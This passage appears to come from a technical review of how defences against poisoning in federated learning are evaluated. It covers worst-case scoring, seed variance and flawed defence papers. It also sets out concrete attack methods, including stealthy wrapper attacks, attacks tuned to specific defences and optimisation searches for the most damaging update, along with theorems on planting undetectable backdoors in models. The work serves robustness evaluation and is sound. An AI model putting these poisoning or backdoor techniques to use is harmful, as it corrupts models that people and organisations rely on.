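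### Why a mean over attacks misleads

Suppose an operator has to choose between two defences and knows the accuracy each keeps under four attacks:

| Attack | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 70% |
| 2 | 86% | 71% |
| 3 | 84% | 69% |
| 4 | 42% | 66% |
| Mean | 75% | 69% |
| Minimum | 42% | 66% |

Defence A has the higher mean accuracy, but an attacker who knows about defence A will use attack 4 and reduce accuracy to 42%. The same attacker can reduce accuracy only to 66% against defence B. The operator should choose B, unless attack 4 is much harder to carry out than the others.

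The mean also depends on how many weak attacks the evaluator includes. If we add four attacks that leave A at 88% and B at 70%, A's mean rises to 81.5% and B's to 69.5%, but the minimums stay the same and neither defence is any safer. The minimum is the $R(T)$ defined earlier, an upper bound on the true worst case. The mean can't be lower than the minimum, so it is also an upper bound, but a looser one.

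A mean over attacks makes sense if nobody is choosing the attack. If the danger is faulty sensors, and the operator knows roughly how often each fault occurs, a mean weighted by those frequencies estimates the expected accuracy. Averages over defences, like those in the table of FLPoison's attacks, are appropriate when the attacker does not know which defence the server uses.

The summary charts in *ByzFL*, a software library for such tests (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), show the minimum over attacks by default. González and colleagues argue that a defence often does well against the attacks its designers considered and worse against others. However, their measure scores each run by its best round, a flaw it shares with Shejwalkar and colleagues' production tests.

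FLPoison's tables of results contain only averages, over either attacks or defences, so a reader can't find out from them which attack does most damage to a given defence. For backdoors, Zhang and colleagues also combine accuracy and success rate in a single score:

$$\mathrm{TDR}=\frac{\text{accuracy under attack}}{\text{accuracy without attack}}+1-\mathrm{ASR}.$$

A perfect defence scores 2, and the best in FLPoison scored about 1.75. A score of 1.5 could mean that the model keeps all its accuracy and the backdoor works half the time, or that the model loses half its accuracy and the backdoor never works. An operator would treat these cases very differently, so it is better to report accuracy and the backdoor's success rate separately. Chen and colleagues likewise ask for an attack's success, its stability and the damage to ordinary accuracy to be reported together.

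The reversal in the example also occurs in real results. In *FUSE*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several defences in federations that give extra weight to clients for whom the model works badly. On AGNews, a set of news articles sorted by topic, FLTrust averaged 77.6% accuracy over seven attacks and Krum averaged 74.8%. Under the worst attack for each defence, accuracy was 64.3% with FLTrust and 72.2% with Krum.

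### Chance, and runs that never finish

Results vary between training runs because the starting parameters, the order of examples and often the choice of clients are random. Zhang and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor any measure of spread. Suppose accuracy under attack has a standard deviation of 4 points between runs. If we run each of two defences once, the difference between them has a standard deviation of $4\sqrt2\approx5.7$ points, so a 5-point lead could easily be due to chance. With five runs each, the standard deviation of the difference falls to about 2.5 points. FLPoison's averages pool many runs, so much of this random variation should cancel out.

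Reporting the minimum has the opposite problem, because the lowest result often comes from an unlucky run. If seven attacks each leave 75% accuracy on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points across runs, the lowest of seven single runs, one per attack, will average about 71%. Evaluators can correct for this by finding the worst attack with one set of random seeds and then measuring it again with new seeds.

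Krum's 72.2% on AGNews comes from averaging the results of each attack over five seeds and then taking the lowest average. Sun and colleagues instead find the worst attack for each seed and then average those results. This lowers Krum to 64.4% and leaves FLTrust at 64.3%, so Krum's lead shrinks from 7.9 points to 0.1. The second measure assumes an attacker who can foresee which attack will do best in a particular run, while the first assumes one who has to choose beforehand. Real attackers are probably somewhere in between, since they can watch the global model and change tactics.

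Some runs fail altogether. Sun and colleagues usefully report how many of the five seeds finished, but they average only over those that did, which inflates the scores of methods that sometimes collapse. Their own defence, FUSE, kept 77.8% accuracy on AGNews under the worst attack, 13.4 points ahead of the best rival. That figure covers four seeds, because one run under sign flipping did not finish. If we count the missing run as random guessing (25%, since AGNews has four topics), the average drops to about 67% and the lead to about 3 points.

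FUSE's lead is more convincing on the three image datasets. Sun and colleagues compared it with FLTrust seed by seed, which removes some of the variation that affects both. FUSE did better with every seed, and the 95% intervals for its lead were 20.2 to 37.8 points on CIFAR-10, 12.3 to 21.9 on EMNIST (handwritten characters) and 1.6 to 6.3 on MNIST. Intervals from five seeds are rough, but they are far more informative than a ranking.

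*Byzantine-Resilient Zero-Order Optimization for Communication-Efficient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) presents such results clearly. For a language task called SNLI, its table gives 84.9 ± 0.2% without an attack, then 83.5 ± 0.5%, 77.0 ± 0.8%, 78.7 ± 1.0% and 79.6 ± 0.9% under four attacks, and 77.0% in a worst-case column. The only drawback is that these figures, like those in *ByzFL*, come from the best round of each run.

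### Clients and classes that do worse than average

Overall accuracy is an average, so a model can keep most of it while failing some of its users. Sun and colleagues therefore also report accuracy for the tenth of clients with the lowest accuracy. Under the worst attack on CIFAR-10, FLTrust's accuracy was 43.8% overall and 30.5% for those clients.

A defence can cause such gaps by rejecting honest clients whose data are unusual. In Sun and colleagues' set-up, clients with high losses send larger updates. H-nobs, a defence that filters updates by size, rejected between 22% and 36% of the updates from the highest-loss fifth of honest clients, depending on the dataset.

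Classes can differ just as much. Khan and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10 with the trimmed mean, first with equally common classes and then after removing 90% of the examples from every class but one. They attacked both models with the Fang attack:

| | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Equal classes, overall accuracy | 70.8% | 42.7% |
| Unequal classes, overall accuracy | 68% | 48% |
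| Unequal classes, average over classes | 52% | 27% |
| Unequal classes, the common class | 86.2% | 64.3% |

The model with unequal classes became very poor at most of its task, as shown by the average over classes, which weights each class equally. It looks more robust by overall accuracy because the common class makes up over half of the remaining data (10 parts in 19) and the attack hurt that class less than the others. A hospital that wants to recognise a rare disease should look at the accuracy for that disease.

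### Six faults in defence papers

In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers that propose defences and found six common faults in their tests. To see how much these faults matter, they re-ran three defences, including the trimmed mean and FedRecover, which stores clients' updates during training and uses them to repair a poisoned model without retraining it from scratch. An earlier version of the survey, *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2023), gives some of the figures in more detail.

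| Fault | How common in the 50 papers | Effect on the trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|
| Easy datasets | about 30% rely on MNIST | lost 2 points on MNIST, 17 on FEMNIST, 32 on CIFAR-10 |
| Similar data on all clients | about 50% | kept 80% on moderately uneven data, 59% on very uneven data |
| Slow training algorithm | about 40% use FedSGD | lost 15 points on MNIST with FedSGD, 2 with FedAvg |
| No cross-device test | 76% | not tested |
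| Simple attacks | about 40% use nothing stronger | kept 59% under the Fang attack, 51% under a stronger one |
| Overall accuracy only | 96% | most clients fell below the overall figure under attack |

The first row needs some care. Khan and colleagues write that about 30% of the papers use only MNIST, but their own list of the 50 papers contains six that do, or 12%. The 2023 version explains the difference, because there the 30% are papers that base most of their conclusions on MNIST, and some of them also use other datasets. Both versions state that the trimmed mean lost less than 1% on MNIST, and the 2025 version puts the loss on CIFAR-10 at up to 50%. In the 2023 version, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 96.7% on MNIST after the attack and from 82% to 50% on CIFAR-10, so the 50% looks like the remaining accuracy rather than the loss.

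Khan and colleagues call MNIST "intrinsically robust", which is too strong given the damage PoisonedFL did there. The mistake is to treat success on an easy task as evidence about harder ones.

Papers use "heterogeneous" to describe very different kinds of data. Fang and colleagues' split puts clients into one group per class and gives each group extra examples of its class. Clients in the same group then have similar data, and all have about the same amount. A Dirichlet split makes each client different in both mix and amount, which is closer to real federations. The 21-point drop on clothing pictures (Fashion-MNIST) mentioned earlier was with a Dirichlet split. When Khan and colleagues made the data more uneven using Fang's split, the trimmed mean under the same attack lost only 9 points, from 84% to 75%. A paper that reports robustness on heterogeneous data should therefore name the splitting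 method and its parameter.

The argument about slow algorithms is less convincing. The 15-point loss comes from the original FedRecover paper, which used FedSGD for 2,000 training rounds. Khan and colleagues reached 98.7% with a well-tuned FedAvg in 50 rounds, so the attacker had much less time. That helps if training then stops, but many federations keep training as new data arrive, and attacks like PoisonedFL build up over time. FLPoison's results also contain exceptions. On uniform MNIST data, for example, accuracy under the ALIE attack was 88.7% with FedSGD but 53.1% with FedOpt.

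The Stack Overflow experiment described earlier was the re-run for the missing cross-device tests. FedRecover could not run in a cross-device federation, because it needs a history of updates from each client and most phones rarely take part. Even on a small scale, it needs a lot of storage. The updates from 1,000 rounds of a simulated MNIST federation took up about 200 gigabytes. Other defences need extra computing time instead. In FLPoison's timings on MNIST, Divide-and-Conquer took 735 times as long as plain averaging.

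Simple attacks include noise, label flipping and sign flipping. The stronger attack in the table, one of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's, took the trimmed mean 8 points lower than the Fang attack did on the same data. Khan and colleagues consider the choice of attack among the most important parts of a test. They also designed an attack specifically against FLDetector, the third defence they re-ran, and it mostly escaped detection.

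### What happened to FedRecover

FedRecover shows how several of these faults can combine. It reports most of its results on MNIST with FedSGD. Khan and colleagues couldn't obtain the original code, so they reimplemented it from the paper, and their MNIST results matched the published ones. The attack reduced accuracy from 92% to 80%, and FedRecover brought it back to 91%. But the repaired models were still less accurate than models that honest clients trained from scratch, by 11 points on FEMNIST and 19 points on CIFAR-10.

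These tests assumed that the server had already identified every malicious client. When the server missed half of them and excluded half of the honest ones, FedRecover reached 59% on FEMNIST, compared with 57% for the poisoned model and 82% for honest training.

The 2023 results also contain a problem that Khan and colleagues don't discuss. They measure how far the repaired model falls short of honest training, and conclude that FedRecover generally works well when clients' data differ only a little. But the accuracies they list for Fashion-MNIST show that the repair sometimes made the model worse:

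| Data split | Honest training | Poisoned model | After FedRecover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang, mildly uneven (0.3) | 85.2% | 78.7% | 78.3% |
| Fang, more uneven (0.7) | 85.2% | 61.1% | 72.6% |
| Fang, extremely uneven (1.0) | 84.6% | 35.8% | 46.9% |
| Dirichlet, less uneven (0.7) | 84.7% | 77.3% | 76.5% |
| Dirichlet, more uneven (0.3) | 85.0% | 73.7% | 71.7% |

In three of the five cases, the operator would have done slightly better by keeping the poisoned model. FedRecover helped only where the attack had done severe damage. A paper on repairing models should therefore compare the repaired model with both the poisoned model and the ideal one.

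FedRecover can also lose its saving in communication. It reached about 76% accuracy on FEMNIST with 40 rounds' worth of fresh client updates, while Khan and colleagues reached about 80% by training a new model on honest clients for 40 rounds.

### A checklist for readers

Someone who has to judge a paper on a defence can ask the following:

- What accuracy remained under the most damaging attack? If the paper gives only a mean over attacks, look for the full grid in an appendix or the published code.
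- How did the plain mean do under the same attacks? If it survived, the test says little about the defence.
- Did anyone tune the attacks to this defence, or did they keep default settings such as ALIE's formula?
- How many clients were malicious, and does that number satisfy the defence's own conditions? Look for results at several shares.
- Did the server receive help that a real one would lack, such as the true number of attackers or a clean dataset?
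- Do the dataset, the split between clients, the training algorithm and the number of rounds resemble the intended deployment? Success on MNIST alone is weak evidence.
- How many times did the authors repeat each run, how much did the results vary, and what happened to runs that collapsed?
- Which round does the score come from? The best round suits only an operator who can recognise it.
- How did the worst-off clients and the rarest classes fare, with and without the attack?
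- For a backdoor, does the paper give both the success rate and the ordinary accuracy, including accuracy under the defence with no attacker?

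## Why no list of attacks can be complete

A reader can judge only the attacks that an evaluator ran. The developers of the trust-score tool described at the start left out attack tests because they thought there were too many possibilities. They could have meant four things: a full test takes too many runs, an attacker's choices form a continuous space, attackers can combine known attacks, or every new defence leads to new attacks. These arguments differ in strength, and none proves that a tester can't find the worst attack.

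### The cost of a full grid

FLPoison's grid in *SoK* has 2,040 settings but holds several things fixed that an attacker could vary. Suppose an evaluator adds five shares of malicious clients, five attack strengths and three patterns of participation (every round, random sampling and a single burst), then repeats each run five times. The total is

$$2{,}040\times5\times5\times3\times5=765{,}000\ \text{runs}.$$

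Testing these combinations would take one GPU about 87 years, assuming an hour each, and would still cover only MNIST and CIFAR-10. Some combinations would take longer than an hour. In FLPoison's timings on MNIST, training took 97 times as long with the Fang attack as with no attack, because the attacker has to run Krum many times. But a few attacks, such as Mimic, have no strength setting to vary, so they would need fewer runs.

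This is mainly a problem of money, since a thousand GPUs would finish in about a month. Nobody needs to run every combination, but because the factors interact, an evaluator needs more than the 44 settings that would otherwise be enough to predict the whole grid (one baseline, plus one for each further attack, defence, dataset and so on). ALIE, for example, did great damage in FLPoison's MNIST tests and almost none in its CIFAR-10 tests. An evaluator who could afford all 765,000 runs would still have tested only 15 attacks.

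### A continuous space of updates

A model poisoner can send any vector as an update. If the attacker controls $m$ clients for $T$ rounds and the model has $d$ parameters, an attack consists of $m\times T$ vectors with $d$ numbers each. The attacker may react to what happens during training, but once we fix the randomness in the rest of the system, any strategy produces one such set of vectors.

FLPoison's CIFAR-10 model, a ResNet-18, has about 11.2 million parameters. Four malicious clients over 500 rounds therefore choose

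$$4\times500\times11.2\ \text{million}\approx22\ \text{billion numbers}.$$

The only adjustable number in sign flipping is its strength $\lambda$. For given honest updates, varying $\lambda$ traces a single curve through this 22-billion-dimensional space, and testing five strengths checks five points on that curve. Even if the attacker had only two options for each of the 22 billion numbers, the count of possible attacks would have nearly 7 billion digits. Data poisoners have less freedom, but a client with 2,500 CIFAR-10 pictures still controls 7.7 million pixel values as well as the labels.

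Testing can work even when the number of options is infinite. Engineers can't load a bridge with every weight up to 40 tonnes, but a bridge that carries 40 tonnes will also carry any lighter load. Testers could reason about attacks in much the same way if stronger attacks always did more harm, or if similar attacks always had similar effects.

Krum breaks both assumptions. In the example by Xie and colleagues described earlier, six honest clients send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three malicious clients all send the same negative value. Here is what Krum returns as that value changes:

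| Malicious value | Krum's output |
|---|---|
| −0.02 | 0 |
| −0.10 | −0.10 |
| −0.21 | −0.21 |
| −0.23 | 0.14 |
| −0.30 | 0.14 |

The attack works only between −0.04 and −0.22. Someone who tested a weak version (−0.02) and a strong one (−0.30) would have seen no harm and might have assumed that everything in between was safe. A tester can find the harmful range by trying more values when there is only one coordinate, but no grid of tests is fine enough for billions of coordinates, so the tester has to search for damaging attacks or prove something about the rule.

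### Mixed, layered and switching attacks

Most evaluators have all the malicious clients use the same attack throughout training, but a real attacker doesn't have to. FLPoison's 15 attacks form 105 pairs that two groups of clients could use side by side. If the attacker instead picks any one of the 15 attacks each round, there are $15^{500}$ possible schedules over 500 rounds, a number with 589 digits.

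Most of these combinations are probably no worse than their parts, but some are, so a defence can pass a test against each of two attacks and still fail when they are combined. In *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested FreqFed, a defence that keeps the largest cluster of similar updates, in a simulation with 30 clients. FreqFed resisted both Neurotoxin and IPM when all the malicious clients used the same attack. When half used Neurotoxin and half used IPM, the clustering failed and the model's performance dropped sharply.

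Mixing attacks also sometimes did less damage than using one alone. Balance, a defence that compares each update with one computed from the server's own clean data, lost more than 40 points of accuracy when all the attackers used Neurotoxin. It lost fewer than 40 when half of them switched to IPM or to a third attack, perhaps because fewer clients were then using the most effective attack.

In *FedGuard*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran seven attacks at once and argued that a mistake in handling one attack can help another succeed. If the server accepts a subtly poisoned update, the global model shifts. Honest clients then send unusually large corrections in the next round, which makes a different kind of malicious update look normal by comparison.

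This mechanism is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate it. In the most detailed one, seven of eight clients were malicious, each with its own attack. The model trained with Bulyan ended with 9.5% accuracy on MNIST, no better than guessing. But Bulyan needs far more honest clients than malicious ones, so it would probably have failed even if all seven had used the same attack. A fair test would compare the mixture with each attack alone, at a malicious share that the defence is meant to handle.

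Attackers can also wrap one attack inside another. *Poisoning with A Pill* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a wrapper that works with many existing attacks. The attacker picks a thin path through the network, mostly one neuron or channel per layer, and applies the existing attack only there. The attacker then fills in the remaining parameters with an estimate of an honest update and rescales both parts so that the whole update resembles other clients' updates in length and direction.

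They tested the wrapper on clothing pictures (Fashion-MNIST) with 50 clients, ten of them malicious. These are some of the error rates when clients had similar data:

| Attack | Aggregation rule | No attack | Attack alone | Attack with wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign flipping | Multi-Krum | 10.5% | 10.8% | 76.4% |
| Fang (trimmed-mean version) | FLTrust | 10.7% | 10.9% | 57.6% |
| Min-Max | Bulyan | 10.5% | 33.0% | 32.7% |
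| Sign flipping | Plain mean | 10.9% | 94.3% | 66.7% |

An evaluator who tested Multi-Krum with ordinary sign flipping would have recorded almost no damage. The wrapper raised the error in 23 of 28 combinations of attack and rule, although some of the increases were tiny. But it weakened sign flipping against the plain mean, where the attacker has no filter to evade. Evaluators therefore have to run each attack with and without the wrapper, so one optional wrapper doubles the list of attacks and three independent ones multiply it by eight.

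Malicious clients can behave honestly some of the time, for instance to build up trust. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers attackers who each decide in every round whether to poison. Suppose ten malicious clients each toss a coin to decide. On average five of them poison, so the server might use a filter that always removes the five most suspicious updates. Even if the filter ranks updates perfectly, it leaves poisoned updates in 38% of rounds and removes honest ones in another 38%. If the server always removed ten, it would lose five honest updates per round on average. The paper's defence adapts the number it removes, but it requires the server to know at least two clients that are certainly honest.

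### New defences invite new attacks

Some attacks make sense only once a particular defence exists. Centered clipping, for example, limits how far each update can lie from a running average of past updates. An attack called ROP aims its malicious updates at a chosen angle to the same kind of average, instead of directly against it. In Yue and colleagues' tests, centered clipping failed completely against ROP on all three tasks.

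Yue and colleagues also built a hybrid defence in which the server tries several aggregation rules each round and keeps whichever result does best on 100 held-out examples. It avoided severe failures against almost all the existing attacks they tried. They then designed an attack, Trapsetter, which steers the model towards parameters that are close to the honest ones but perform badly. Against the hybrid defence, Trapsetter did 5 to 15% more damage than other leading attacks. If they had published the defence without Trapsetter, readers would have overrated the defence.

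In *FedGuard*, the server sends every client a small batch of examples to include in its training, then checks how confidently each returned model classifies them. It decides which clients to exclude using a classifier it has trained on simulated versions of known attacks. But malicious clients receive the batch too, so they know which examples the server will check. An obvious attack is to train properly on those examples and poison everything else. Jiang and colleagues tested FedGuard against seven standard attacks, none designed to exploit this weakness.

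These cases show that an evaluator has to update the list for each new defence, and that a standard benchmark will tend to overstate the robustness of defences developed after it. They don't prove that every defence can be broken. A server that ignores all updates, for instance, is immune to poisoning, although it learns nothing.

### Why past passes give no odds

If 15 test attacks and the next attack were all independent random draws from the same population, we could conclude that a defence that survived the 15 tests would probably survive the next attack. If a share $q$ of that population defeats the defence, it survives all 15 tests with probability $(1-q)^{15}$. This falls to 5% when $q\approx18\%$, so we could say with 95% confidence that at most about 18% of attacks in the population would succeed.

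But testers take attacks from published papers rather than drawing them at random, and many published attacks are variations on one idea. Min-Max and Min-Sum, for instance, differ only in how they measure whether a malicious update is close enough to the benign ones, so passing both tests is hardly more informative than passing one.

Attackers don't choose attacks at random. If one of 1,000 possible attacks defeats a defence, fifteen random tests will miss it 98.5% of the time. An attacker who also picked at random would succeed once in a thousand attempts on average, but one who knows how to find the weakness would succeed every time. So even a perfect estimate of the share of attacks that work would not give the probability of a successful attack.

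Multi-Krum had withstood seven attacks on MNIST before PoisonedFL broke it. Laplace's rule of succession, a common formula for such cases, gives a defence that has passed $k$ tests a probability of $(k+1)/(k+2)$ of passing the next, which was 89% here. That figure was meaningless even before the defence failed, because PoisonedFL's designers had deliberately looked for something that the earlier attacks lacked.

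If the test pictures are a random sample of those the model will process, the evaluator can calculate a valid margin of error for the model's accuracy under a given attack, but that margin doesn't cover attacks the evaluator didn't run.

### Backdoors that are hard to detect

Two groups of theorems limit, at least for backdoors, how far an evaluator can rely on inspecting the finished model for signs of tampering instead of testing it against a list of attacks.

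In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) introduced the edge-case attack described earlier and proved several results about backdoors in general. One concerns a defender who has both a ReLU network $f$ (whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass on positive ones) and the correct labelling function $g$, and wants to know whether $f(x)=g(x)$ for every input $x$ in $[0,1]^n$. They proved that this problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

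They start from 3-SAT, a standard NP-hard problem, which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of $m$ clauses. Each clause has three conditions, at least one of which must hold. They build a network with one input per variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. For each clause, the network computes a number $f_i(x)$ between 0 and 1, which at inputs of 0s and 1s equals 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. The network's output is

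$$f(x)=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{m}f_i(x)-m+1\Big).$$

If all the clauses hold, the sum is $m$ and the output is 1; otherwise, the sum is at most $m-1$ and the output is 0. Wang and colleagues also show that inputs between 0 and 1 can't produce a positive output unless some input of 0s and 1s does. If $g$ is zero everywhere, $f$ differs from $g$ exactly when some assignment satisfies all the clauses. A fast method for comparing the two functions would therefore solve 3-SAT.

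The theorem is a worst-case result, so it shows that some networks are hard to check, but not that ordinary federated training produces such networks. It also counts every difference between $f$ and $g$ as a backdoor, including innocent mistakes, and assumes the defender has a perfect labelling function, which no real defender has. It concerns only the finished model, so it doesn't rule out preventing backdoors during training.

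Another of their results is meant to show that gradient-based searches will miss backdoors in very rare regions of the input space, but the printed proof contains an error. It assumes that inputs are uniformly distributed over $[0,1]^n$, places the backdoor where the average coordinate is at least ½, and states that this region is exponentially small. The region actually contains half of all inputs, because ½ is the mean of the distribution.

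The proof is easy to repair by raising the threshold to ¾. Let $f$ be zero everywhere and let

$$g(x)=\max\Big(0,\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i-\frac34\Big).$$

By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, a random input then falls in the region where the two functions differ with probability at most $e^{-n/8}$. For inputs with 784 coordinates, the size of an MNIST picture, that is about 3 in $10^{43}$. Outside the region, both functions and their gradients are zero, so a search that starts at a random point has no gradient to follow. But the result limits only one kind of search on one artificial example. A defender who tried an all-white picture or looked at the weights would find the difference at once.

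Wang and colleagues also link backdoors to evasion. If small alterations to a set of inputs can fool a fully connected ReLU network, then changing the weights of one layer can make the network produce the same errors on the unaltered inputs while keeping its outputs on the other examples the same. The proof requires the examples' activations in that layer to be linearly independent, so the layer must receive at least as many inputs as there are examples. The proof shows only that the harmful weights exist, and a malicious client would still have to get the server's aggregation rule to produce them.

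Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved stronger results about a different attacker, a company that trains a model for a customer and secretly keeps a key. With the key, the company can slightly alter any input so that the model's answer changes. They call the backdoor undetectable if no polynomial-time method can tell the model from an honestly trained one. There are two versions of the result, which differ in what the customer can examine:

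- If the customer can only query the model, the company can plant an undetectable backdoor in a model from any training procedure. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse), as most of modern cryptography does.
- If the customer sees all the weights and the training data, Goldwasser and colleagues have constructions only for particular kinds of model. The main one uses random Fourier features, a network with one hidden layer whose weights stay random while the output layer is trained. It assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. A similar construction for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks relies on the hardness of finding a sparse pattern hidden in random data.

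The construction for the first case uses digital signatures. The company adds a component that treats part of every input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the component changes the model's answer. Without the key, finding a valid signature is infeasible, so testing more inputs hardly helps. If a tester could do no better than guess a 128-bit code, a trillion guesses would have about a 3 in $10^{27}$ chance of success. The construction does not hide the component, so someone who examined the weights might notice it, but they still could not find an input that triggers it.

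In the second case, the company follows the prescribed training algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers that determine the hidden weights. If an efficient verifier never certifies a model that a small change to the input can fool, it has to reject the backdoored models. Since it can't distinguish them from clean models produced by the same algorithm, it also has to reject nearly all of those, even if they are robust.

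An evaluator can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, however a company built its model, averaging the model's outputs over many noisy copies of an input makes the averaged model insensitive to alterations much smaller than the noise. But more noise makes the model less accurate, and a company that knows the noise level can design a backdoor that uses larger alterations.

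In federated learning, the server is the party most like this company. A dishonest server could add the signature component after the last round, and clients who only queried the model would never find it. A malicious client is in a much weaker position because it doesn't choose the initial random weights and the server mixes its update with everyone else's. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect that backdoors planted by poisoning data are usually detectable.

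The two papers' theorems rule out a general guarantee that enough testing of a finished model will reveal any backdoor. They don't show that ordinary poisoning attacks are hard to find. Anyone with a few hundred labelled test examples can easily detect an attack that cuts accuracy from 85% to 40%, whereas an undetectable backdoor must leave ordinary accuracy almost unchanged.

### When one test can stand for many

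The best objection to this argument is that testers do not need a complete list, since $R(A)$ depends only on the worst attack. One attack dominates another if it always leaves the model with equal or lower accuracy, and a tester can drop the dominated attack without changing $R(A)$.

When a few attacks dominate all the others, a tester needs to run only those few, even if the full set is infinite. In the ten-client example, eight honest clients sent values between −0.4 and 0.8, and two malicious clients could send any numbers. The median always falls between 0.05 and 0.35, and the trimmed mean between 0.03 and 0.37. A tester can establish these ranges with two calculations per rule, one with both malicious values very low and one with both very high. Under these rules, raising one client's value can never lower the result, so the extremes dominate everything in between. Krum lacks this property,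 which is why its weak range was so easy to miss.

It also helps that every poisoning attack has to act through the aggregated update. Suppose the server weights 20 clients equally and shrinks any update longer than 1 to length 1. Four malicious clients can then contribute at most $4/20=0.2$ to the length of the average update in a round. This bound holds even if they mix attacks, wrap them, switch between them or use one that nobody has invented yet, so it covers combinations that no tester could enumerate.

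It is hard to work out how one round's update will affect the accuracy of the trained model. An update to a ResNet-18 has 11.2 million coordinates, each with a low and a high extreme, so even if only the extremes matter, there are $2^{11.2\ \text{million}}$ ways to combine them in one round. For a small step, the attacker can choose the more harmful extreme for each coordinate separately, much as the Fang attack does. But the choices that do the most harm in each round may not do the most harm over a whole training run. PoisonedFL usually did more damage than the Fang attack by pushing the model in the same random direction every round.

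Bounds on single rounds also add up. In the clipping example, the bound of 0.2 per round means the malicious clients' direct contributions could total 100 over 500 rounds. Honest clients then train from the shifted model, and their updates may undo some of that movement or make it worse. A guarantee about accuracy has to bound this feedback as well, which certificates for training attempt to do.

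Whether one attack makes another redundant also depends on the defence and the threat model. Large IPM updates do more harm than small ones under the plain mean, but only small ones work under Krum. Label flipping looks redundant in a test that includes stronger attacks, except where clients send examples instead of updates. A tester can therefore drop an attack for good only with a proof that it is redundant under the aggregation rule being tested, because past results support only a guess.

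One devastating attack is enough to reject a defence, even if the list of attacks is incomplete. But when a defence withstands every attack on the list, a missing one could still defeat it, so the evaluator has to look for a stronger attack on that particular defence or prove that there isn't one.

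## Searching for the strongest attack against a given defence

An evaluator who wants a stronger attack on one particular defence can treat the task as an optimisation problem. The damage is the objective, and the defence supplies the constraints. If the defence rejects any update for which one of its measurements $h_j$ is above zero, the attacker solves

$$\max_{a\in A}\ \mathrm{damage}(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h_j(a)\le 0\ \text{ for every } j .$$

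Defences such as the median don't reject whole updates, so the evaluator puts the aggregation rule inside the objective instead. Fang and colleagues took this approach early on, writing their attacks on Krum, the median and the trimmed mean as optimisation problems.

Nobody can solve the full search problem for a neural network, because the attacker chooses billions of numbers and measuring the damage takes a complete training run. Practical searches therefore vary only a few numbers, look at one round at a time, or replace the final damage with a measure that is quicker to compute.

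### One direction and one number

The simplest search varies only the strength of an attack. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr introduced it in 2021, and Shejwalkar and colleagues later named it Dyn-Opt. As in Min-Max, the malicious clients all send $\bar\Delta+\gamma p$, the honest average plus a step of size $\gamma$ in a fixed harmful direction $p$. But Min-Max only keeps the malicious update close to the honest ones, while a Dyn-Opt attacker runs the server's actual rule on each candidate and looks for

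$$\max_{\gamma}\ \big\lVert\bar\Delta-\mathrm{Agg}(\gamma)\big\rVert ,$$

where $\mathrm{Agg}(\gamma)$ is the server's output when the malicious clients use strength $\gamma$. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr fixed the direction because most robust rules are not differentiable, so an attacker can't simply follow a gradient.

The search differs for each rule. Against Krum, the attacker looks for the largest $\gamma$ at which Krum still selects a malicious update. Against norm-bounding, the attacker scales the malicious update to exactly the permitted length, as Mozaffari and colleagues describe.

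The earlier ten-client example shows how the search works on a trimmed mean. Eight honest clients send values between −0.4 and 0.8 with a mean of 0.2, and two malicious clients each send $0.2-\gamma$. The server drops the two lowest and two highest values.

| $\gamma$ | Malicious value | Trimmed mean | Distance from 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
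| 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.033 | 0.167 |
| 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.033 | 0.167 |

The damage stops growing at $\gamma=0.6$. Here the search has found the true worst case for one round, because raising a client's value can never lower a trimmed mean. This conclusion depends on a proof about the rule and could not be drawn from the table alone.

The strongest attack is harder to find against Krum. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr start with a large $\gamma$, reduce it when the attack fails and increase it when the attack succeeds, halving the step each time. This works if every $\gamma$ below some threshold succeeds and every $\gamma$ above it fails. That condition doesn't hold in the earlier example with six honest clients and three malicious ones, where Krum selects a malicious value of −0.10 but not −0.02 or −0.30. If the first two tries are $\gamma=1.6$ and 0.8, the search ends near −0.22, the most harmful value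 that Krum accepts. If they are 2 and 1, it skips the harmful range and settles on 0.06, which does much less damage. An evaluator should therefore try several starting values or check a grid of $\gamma$ values first.

The algorithm as printed in the paper can also fail because its steps are too small. It first reduces $\gamma$ by a quarter of the starting value, then by an eighth, and so on, so $\gamma$ never falls below half of the starting value. If every successful $\gamma$ is smaller than that, the search finds nothing. Doubling the initial step fixes this.

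### Choosing the direction

Even with the best $\gamma$, an attack is of little use if it pushes in a poor direction. On MNIST under Krum, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that pushing against the honest average raised the model's accuracy by 4.7 points, while pushing against the signs of its coordinates lowered accuracy by 24.1 points. In the first case, the search had maximised the strength of an attack that helped the model, so distance from the honest average is an imperfect measure of damage.

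They propose that the attacker choose the direction by trying each one in a simulation. An attacker who controls 20 of 100 clients can use those clients' data to simulate a small federation with 20 honest clients and 4 malicious ones. In their tests, the direction that did the most damage in the simulation also did the most damage in the real federation.

These are the losses of accuracy, in percentage points, under the trimmed mean with 20% malicious clients who see all honest updates:

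| Dataset | Fang | Min-Max | Dyn-Opt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (AlexNet) | 15.8 | 41.6 | 45.8 |
| Purchase | 1.8 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| MNIST | 1.8 | 11.6 | 11.0 |
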